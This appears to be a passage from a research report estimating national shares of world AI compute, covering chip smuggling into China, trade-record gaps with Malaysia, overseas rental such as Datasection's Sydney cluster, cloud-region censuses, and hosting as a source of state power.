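The best-known earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) relied partly on reports from six news outlets to estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered this data patchy and probably unreliable.

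In October 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 chips. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table compares both estimates with Epoch AI's figures, in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
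|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's medians are higher because it counts more chips and assumes that more of them are newer models. The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 assumptions about sellers from CNAS.

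CNAS's median estimate for smuggled chips was 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, while Epoch AI's median is about a third of China's total. Their counts of smuggled chips for 2024 are similar, so CNAS probably assumed that China got much more compute from other sources. Uncertainty about legal imports and domestic supply therefore makes the smuggled share more uncertain.

No comparable estimate covers 2026, but prices give some indication. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, and buyers received them within weeks, according to Grunewald and Fist. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Demand has evidently outrun supply, perhaps because investigators have broken up several large smuggling operations.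 The price does not show how many chips are still being smuggled in.

### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Trade data offer a partial check on smuggling that does not depend on detected cases. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Exporters have good reason to hide export-controlled chips from Malaysian officials, but importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs because Chinese law does not forbid their sale.

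If AI servers accounted for the whole $3.2 billion gap, they would amount to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the H100 cases above, or 180,000 at the prices in the Supermicro case. That is 20–27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, a plausible share for one route.

The gap may also have innocent explanations. Import records usually name the country where goods were made, while export records name the last destination the exporter knows of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia has large server factories, so this could account for much of the gap. The two countries may also classify the same equipment under different product codes, as Taiwan and the United States do.

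Goods in transit, legal or not, could contribute to the gap. But the shipment that Malaysian officials seized in June 2026 was worth only about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), and it would take about 250 shipments of that size to account for the whole gap.

Differences in shipping costs and timing are too small to explain a sixfold gap over two years. The data are therefore consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but they do not prove that $3 billion of chips took that route.

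### From "just over 5%" to "about 10%"

Epoch AI's ownership data put China's share of world compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's customs estimate from October 2026 puts it at about 10%. Smuggling can explain most of the difference.

Chinese companies had 1.11 million H100-equivalents in legal Nvidia chips and Huawei chips at the end of 2025. The table adds Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggling to this figure, then divides each sum by a world total of 20 million.

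| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Share of world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 million | Just over 5% | 0% |
| 290,000 | 1.40 million | 7% | 21% |
| 660,000 | 1.77 million | 9% | 37% |
| 1.6 million | 2.71 million | 14% | 59% |

The world total is the same in every row because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips to someone, so adding them to China's total means subtracting them from another owner's. With the median smuggling estimate, China has 9%, and another 230,000 H100-equivalents would bring it to 10%. Some of those could come from smaller Chinese chip designers, or from smuggling somewhat above the median.

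This explanation assumes that the customs estimate includes most smuggled chips. The estimate would include chips that Chinese customs recorded correctly, but not chips that entered under false labels. The explanation also assumes that China's share did not change much between the end of 2025 and the period the customs estimate covers.

The second assumption is doubtful. If the world total grows 2.5 times in 2026, it will reach 50 million H100-equivalents, and China would need 2.7 million more to stay at 9%. Huawei's expected output is less than a third of that. With that output, 590,000 from other designers, a quarter of licensed H200 sales, and as much smuggling as in 2025, China would gain about 2.0 million and its share would fall to 7.6%. Even if Beijing let in all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the share would be just under 9%. Either the customs figure of 10% is a little high for late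 2026, or these supply estimates miss some of China's chips.

The choice of unit can affect China's estimated share as much as smuggling does. Europe 2031 used Epoch AI's ownership data to calculate that China has around 11% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts. Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt, so China's share of power is about twice its share of compute, even without smuggled chips.

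### Chinese official totals

China's government publishes computing totals but often doesn't state the number format. The table uses the H100's speed in each format to show how much the format matters for the official total of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025.

| If the total is for | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 24 million |
| 16-bit, dense | 1.6 million |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit dense | 0.8 million |
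| 8-bit with sparsity | 0.4 million |

The first reading is impossible because it would give China more compute than the whole world had. The 16-bit dense reading is the most natural, since an official research institute used 16-bit for its total of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. It also gives a total close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.77 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled chips.

But the growth between the two official totals looks too fast. A rise from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in six months would require about 800,000 more H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China gained only about 1.1 million in all of 2025, including smuggled chips. Officials probably widened what they count or mixed number formats, so the close match at the end of the year may be a coincidence.

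Local figures that combine several campuses can be used in a national total if officials count each chip once. But if a company also reports its own cluster in the same computing zone, adding up the announcements counts those chips twice. Satellite images are little help if nobody has said which buildings the local figure covers.

The official totals cannot settle how much smuggled compute China has either, because they include smuggled chips only if the owners report them.

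## Location, ownership and use give different national shares

Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies can get around import limits by renting them from a cloud company abroad. The rented chips never enter China, so they appear under other countries in customs records and ownership data.

### One cluster, three countries

Datasection, a cloud company based in Tokyo, agreed in December 2025 to buy 1,250 servers with about 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips. The servers were for a data center in central Sydney due to open in stages from July 2026, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Asianet Newsable, citing the financial magazine *Barron's*, reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent is a client of Datasection's data centers in Japan and Australia.

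The Sydney cluster would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents. Each way of counting adds them to a different country's total.

| Count | Country | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Australia | The chips are in Sydney |
| Ownership | Japan | Datasection bought the servers |
| Use | China | Tencent reportedly rents them |

The building belongs to yet another company, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, so "owner" in an ownership count has to be defined as the owner of the chips.

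The choice matters more for countries with little computing power than for those with a lot. The cluster equals only 1.4% of the 1.77 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. But at 16 bits it would have roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, while all the Japanese clusters in the Pilz et al. dataset had about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> in May 2025. Assigning the cluster to Japan would more than double the Japanese total.

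The evidence about use is also the weakest. Datasection has announced its purchases and their location, but not its customer. Wccftech reports that unnamed people told the *Financial Times* the customer was Tencent, working through a third party, and that its contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion. Datasection's chief executive, when asked, neither confirmed nor denied that Tencent was the customer.

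A chip's user can also change while the chip stays where it is. The largest item in Datasection's forecast for the year ending March 2027 is 79.9 billion yen from continuing to serve one undisclosed customer. If that customer left and an Australian company rented the Sydney chips instead, the chips would count toward Australia's total by use rather than China's.

*Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the arrangement as a loophole that broke no rule at the time. A new deal of this kind would probably need a license under the American rule of November 2026.

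### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers own and allows for what American AI developers rent from them. The paper's main conclusion is that nobody outside these companies knows the true figure.

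The table adds different amounts of rented compute to the 1.77 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had themselves, including smuggled chips. Shares are calculated from a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The third row is only an illustration.

| Rented H100-equivalents | Total used by Chinese companies | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 million | 9% |
| 670,000 | 2.44 million | 12% |
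| 2 million | 3.77 million | 19% |
| 9 million | 10.77 million | 54% |

The last row is very unlikely, because Chinese payments of $59 billion a year to American cloud companies would be hard to overlook. Renting 9 million H100-equivalents would cost that much if Chinese companies paid what CoreWeave earned in 2025 for each one it had running at the end of the year. At the same rate, renting 670,000 would cost about $4.4 billion a year. The real prices would be higher, because CoreWeave had fewer chips earlier in the year.

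These bounds are based on American providers, so compute rented from companies such as Datasection would be additional. But Chinese cloud companies rent some of their chips to foreign customers, and a full count of use would subtract those from China's total.

IFP's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) reportedly projects that the United States will be using eight times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2026. It also reportedly says that the five largest American developers have an average of ten times as much as the five largest Chinese ones. The gap is reportedly narrower for ByteDance because it rents chips overseas.

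If the United States used eight times as much compute as China, China's share of world use would be at most one-ninth, or 11%, even if no other country used any. That is slightly below the 12% in the second row of the table. The projection therefore fits best if Chinese companies rent an amount near the lower bound, or if their share of the world's chips fell during 2026, as the supply estimates suggest. The two ratios also imply that the leading five developers' share of national use is about 1.25 times as large in the United States as in China.

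### The three counts for the United States and China

The estimates below come from different methods and cover slightly different periods, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting, from customs records | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership, end of 2025, with smuggled chips | 78–94% | 7–14% |
| Use, end of 2025 | No good estimate | 10–17% if rentals are at the lower bound |

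The American share is higher by ownership than by location because American companies run many data centers abroad. It is probably lower by use than by ownership because they rent so much compute to foreigners. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. China's share is probably higher by use than by ownership, since its companies rent compute abroad and foreign companies own few chips in China.

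Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked at who runs data centers outside the United States. They searched 193 countries for projects until the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They recorded the home country of each operator, meaning a company that runs the data center or provides cloud services from it. Because the chips used in most projects are not disclosed, they used investment as a rough measure of compute.

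| Operator | Projects | Investment | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of their total value, because the American projects are much larger. The American share of the value could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the projects without an identified operator. The Chinese figures are probably too low, since China publishes little about its data centers.

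These results help explain why the American share is higher by ownership than by hosting. In the customs estimate, 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. If American companies own 48% of that, it adds almost 9 percentage points to the 72% on American soil, for a total of about 81%, near the bottom of the ownership range. The calculation assumes that American companies own all the chips in the United States, and that operators own the chips they run, which is often but not always true. Many of the 775 projects are also ordinary data centers or were still only planned.

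Even a perfect count of who uses the chips would not show whose AI models run on them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. If an American company runs a downloadable Chinese model on Microsoft's chips in Virginia, the compute is American by location, ownership and use, but a Chinese developer may gain influence and customers from it.

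### Counting cloud regions

Researchers at the University of Oxford count cloud regions, an approach that covers many more countries than the estimates of chips. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. Customers must choose a region when they rent chips, so the provider's website shows which chips each region has.

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins checked in October 2023 which Nvidia chips were available in each cloud region of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They looked for the V100, A100 and H100, and for the A800 and H800, which were made for China. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them at large cloud companies.

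The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of those regions, 101 offered at least one of the five chips, and they were in 30 countries. (The researchers counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China.)

| Regions that offer | China | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five chips | 27 | 22 | 52 |
| V100 (2017) | 19 | 17 | 45 |
| A100 (2020) | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| H100 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

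In the top row, China has 27% of the regions and the United States has 22%. No estimate based on compute puts China ahead. The lower rows match other evidence more closely, because the American regions had newer chips. The one H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands. The researchers found no A800s or H800s for rent anywhere, although Nvidia had sold many to China. Chinese companies may have kept them for their own work.

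The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the census in their 2025 paper on "AI compute sovereignty" (Chinese title *人工智能计算主权*). They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the total to nine, which together hold about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries (The Decoder reports 32). In 24 of the 33 countries the chips were suitable for training models, and in the other nine only for running them.

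The new census also shows how far the host and the operator can differ. The first two columns come from ITPro and the last two from The Decoder.

| | Regions hosted | Share | Regions operated by its companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 20% | 87 | 66% |
| China | 22 | 17% | 39 | 30% |
| European Union | 27 | 20% | 6 | 5% |
| Others | 57 | 43% | 0 | 0% |

(The six regions in the European Union row belong to European providers, including the Swiss company Exoscale.)

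The American share more than triples when the count is by operator instead of host country, and the European Union goes from level with the United States to far behind. The bottom row is zero because all nine providers chosen are American, Chinese or European. A local cloud company in India or Japan could own thousands of chips without being counted.

At least 61 of the 87 regions run by American companies are abroad, yet the customs estimate puts most of the world's compute in the United States. The average region in the United States must therefore be much larger than the average region elsewhere. The experts interviewed for the 2023 census expected this, but none would or could say how many chips any region had. Cloud companies treat the figures as highly confidential.

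### What the region counts miss

According to TIME, the main gaps in the 2023 census are chips that governments own, chips that companies keep for their own use, and designs other than GPUs, such as Google's TPUs. The census also gives a region with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with a hundred thousand.

The omissions can change a country's position. Norway and Finland each had one cloud region in 2023, and neither region had any of the five chips. But Finland already hosted LUMI, a European research machine with 11,912 AMD GPUs. By May 2025, Norway had more recorded cluster performance than Japan. Datasection's cluster in Sydney would also be missing, because Datasection is not one of the nine providers.

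Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Between the two censuses, the number of Chinese regions with AI chips fell from 27 to 22, while China's total compute grew quickly. In South America, the number of countries with such regions fell from four (Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru) to one (Brazil). Providers may have retired old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted. South America probably did not lose most of its AI compute.

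The OECD now publishes an automated version of the census. Its software queries seven providers' systems for the chips offered in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region, and sorts the zones into tiers by their best chip. The top tier includes both the A100 and the B300, which came out about five years later and is many times as fast. The OECD still does not know how many chips each zone has, so its data can show whether a country has modern AI chips for rent but not its share of the world's compute.

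### Countries with little or no AI compute

In about 160 countries, none of the nine providers had a region with AI chips in 2025. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided the world into three groups in 2023. Their "Compute North" was 17 countries, including the United States and China, that had A100s or H100s and could host the training of advanced models. The "Compute South" was 13 countries with only V100s, which the researchers considered more useful for running finished models. All other countries formed the "Compute Desert", which included most poor countries and some rich ones, such as Norway and Qatar.

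The boundary between the first two groups is rough, because a country with tens of thousands of V100s could train a larger model than one with a few A100s. Summit, for example, had only V100s.

World Bank figures on data centers show a similar pattern by income. As of June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity of co-location data centers, whose operators rent space to other companies. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These figures measure capacity in megawatts for computers of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of where AI chips are. Low-income countries' share of AI compute could easily be even lower, because AI data centers cost more and need more reliable power.

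The experts offered two explanations for the concentration. New chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the gap should shrink. Or the early lead may have sustained itself. The first companies to train large models were mostly American, so cloud providers put their best chips near them. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to the United States with little loss of speed, so providers had less reason to build abroad.

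The second explanation applies less to running models. A voice assistant needs to answer quickly, so it helps to have chips near its users. Sending large amounts of data to a distant server can also be expensive. If companies use a larger share of their compute to run models, more of that compute may move to countries where no models are trained.

Developers in a country without AI chips can rent them abroad. A developer in Kenya, for example, can use chips in Ireland if the developer can pay and the provider accepts the customer. The World Bank stresses that compute is easy to trade across borders and that governments should weigh the benefits and drawbacks before promoting data centers at home, and Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point. A local data center makes the supply of compute more secure, but it uses electricity, water and land.

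### Which count to use

**Electricity demand** depends on where the chips are. Ten thousand B300s with their servers and networking need about 20 megawatts, based on the figures for Abilene, plus more for cooling. Australia's grid has to supply that power regardless of who owns or rents the chips. A country's total in megawatts is a better guide to this demand than its total in H100-equivalents, because old chips use more power for the same work.

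**Tax revenue** depends on both hosting and ownership. The host country can tax land, buildings and local wages, but tax on the cloud company's profits depends on where it reports them and on tax treaties. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives local jobs and investment as one reason to track where compute is, and for these the right count is also by host country. None of these benefits rises in proportion to FLOP/s. For example, a building full of B300s does not need more guards and technicians than the same building full of H100s.

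**Access to AI development** depends on use. A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Sydney or Shanghai, so counting chips by location understates what Chinese developers can do and, unless Australian developers can rent the same chips, overstates what they can do. Because contracts begin and end, the best measure would be chip-hours used over a year, but no public source provides this by country.

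**Legal control** is harder to assign to one country, because several governments can have authority over the same chips. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. In the Sydney case, Australia could regulate the data center, Japan could regulate Datasection, and China could give orders to Tencent. No American company runs the cluster, but Nvidia must follow American export rules when it sells the chips.

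### Hosting as a source of national power

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hosting matters because a state can enforce its laws most easily on its own territory. A large data center cannot be moved or hidden. The host government could require developers to have their models and training data audited before a training run begins, and could cut off power to any that refused. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capacity. A country with no AI compute could not stop a training run, though it could still ban a product from its market.

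The main objection is that the companies running data centers also answer to their home governments. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American police and prosecutors obtain warrants for data that American companies hold in any country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 census paper. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) notes that both the American and Chinese governments have shown that they can use their companies' networks abroad for security purposes. A country that attracts an American cloud region to become more independent may therefore also give the US government more influence over its computing.

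The Oxford researchers consider a country's control strongest when domestic companies run the data centers on its territory. By that test, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have "compute sovereignty" in the 2025 census. Even these countries depend on others for chips, since most of the regions use Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

A host government can also shut down a data center more easily than it can use one. It could seize the building, but it would need engineers and software to run the cluster, and the supplier would probably refuse to sell it more chips. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, the seized chips' share of world compute would fall by 60% within a year. Seizure is therefore unattractive for a country that wants to stay in the AI business, though the threat of it may still be useful in a crisis.

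The amount of AI compute a country hosts is a good measure of its power to block or regulate AI work, but a poor measure of its ability to do that work. The distinction matters little for the United States, which leads by a wide margin in both hosting and ownership, but a great deal for countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign companies own or use much of the compute. These countries could disrupt their foreign customers' work, but the United States could stop their supply of new chips.

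Rented compute may add several percentage points to China's share by use, but that part is less secure than the rest. Australia or Japan could order Datasection to drop a Chinese customer, and American officials could refuse licenses for Datasection's next purchase, but none of them could switch off the chips Tencent has in China.
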